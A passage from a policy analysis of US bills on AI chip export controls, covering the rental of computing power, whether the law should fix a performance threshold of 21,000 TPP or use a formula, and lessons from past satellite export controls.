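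This bill is also the most likely to repeat the mistake made with satellites, because it gives allied manufacturers a reason to remove American parts from their machines. Supporters can answer that ASML would struggle to do so quickly, but European satellite makers also took years and still succeeded.

The Remote Access Security Act, which was not among the three bills that Scott approved, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips over the internet. It would settle the doubts about BIS's legal power to issue its November 2026 rule on rented computing, making tighter controls easier to defend in court. But it would not require officials to use this power, so loosening the controls would be no harder than it is now. The rental provisions in AI Overwatch, which Republican Senator Dave McCormick backs, could last longer if negotiators wrote them as a prohibition.

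### Should the law contain a number?

The bill's main line of 21,000 TPP is 58 percent of the B200's performance, and that share will shrink as chips improve. If each new generation repeated the 2.3-fold jump from the H200 to Blackwell, the line would age like this:

| Generation | Leading chip's TPP | 21,000 as a share of it | A line fixed at 58 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 36,000 | 58% | 21,000 |
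| One later | 82,000 | 26% | 48,000 |
| Two later | 186,000 | 11% | 109,000 |

The last column shows what would happen if Congress wrote a formula into the law that raised the threshold as the technology advanced. The threshold wouldn't become outdated, but the B200 could be sold to China after a single generation. A formula preserves an American lead, while a fixed number limits how much computing power China gets. These aims reflect the two theories of chip controls that have divided Trump's advisers, and Congress would have to choose between them even if it called the threshold a technical matter.

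If the aim is to limit China's computing power, a fixed threshold is better, and the reason to raise it would be Chinese companies' ability to make similar chips in quantity, not American progress. A bigger worry is that TPP will stop being a good measure, as MTOPS did once buyers could link computers together. BIS could still add stricter rules under its existing powers, but for two years only another act of Congress could correct the statutory definition.

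The June text calls for some of the right evidence. The strategy would have to compare Chinese and American chip production, and judge whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American products. The central claim of those who favour sales is that it would, but the administration has never published an answer to that question.

But the Commerce Department would have to answer only once, unless it wanted to change the thresholds. Regular reviews would be better. Congress left the satellite controls in place for ten years without requiring anyone to show that they still worked. It asked for the study in 2009, received it in 2012 and changed the law within nine months.
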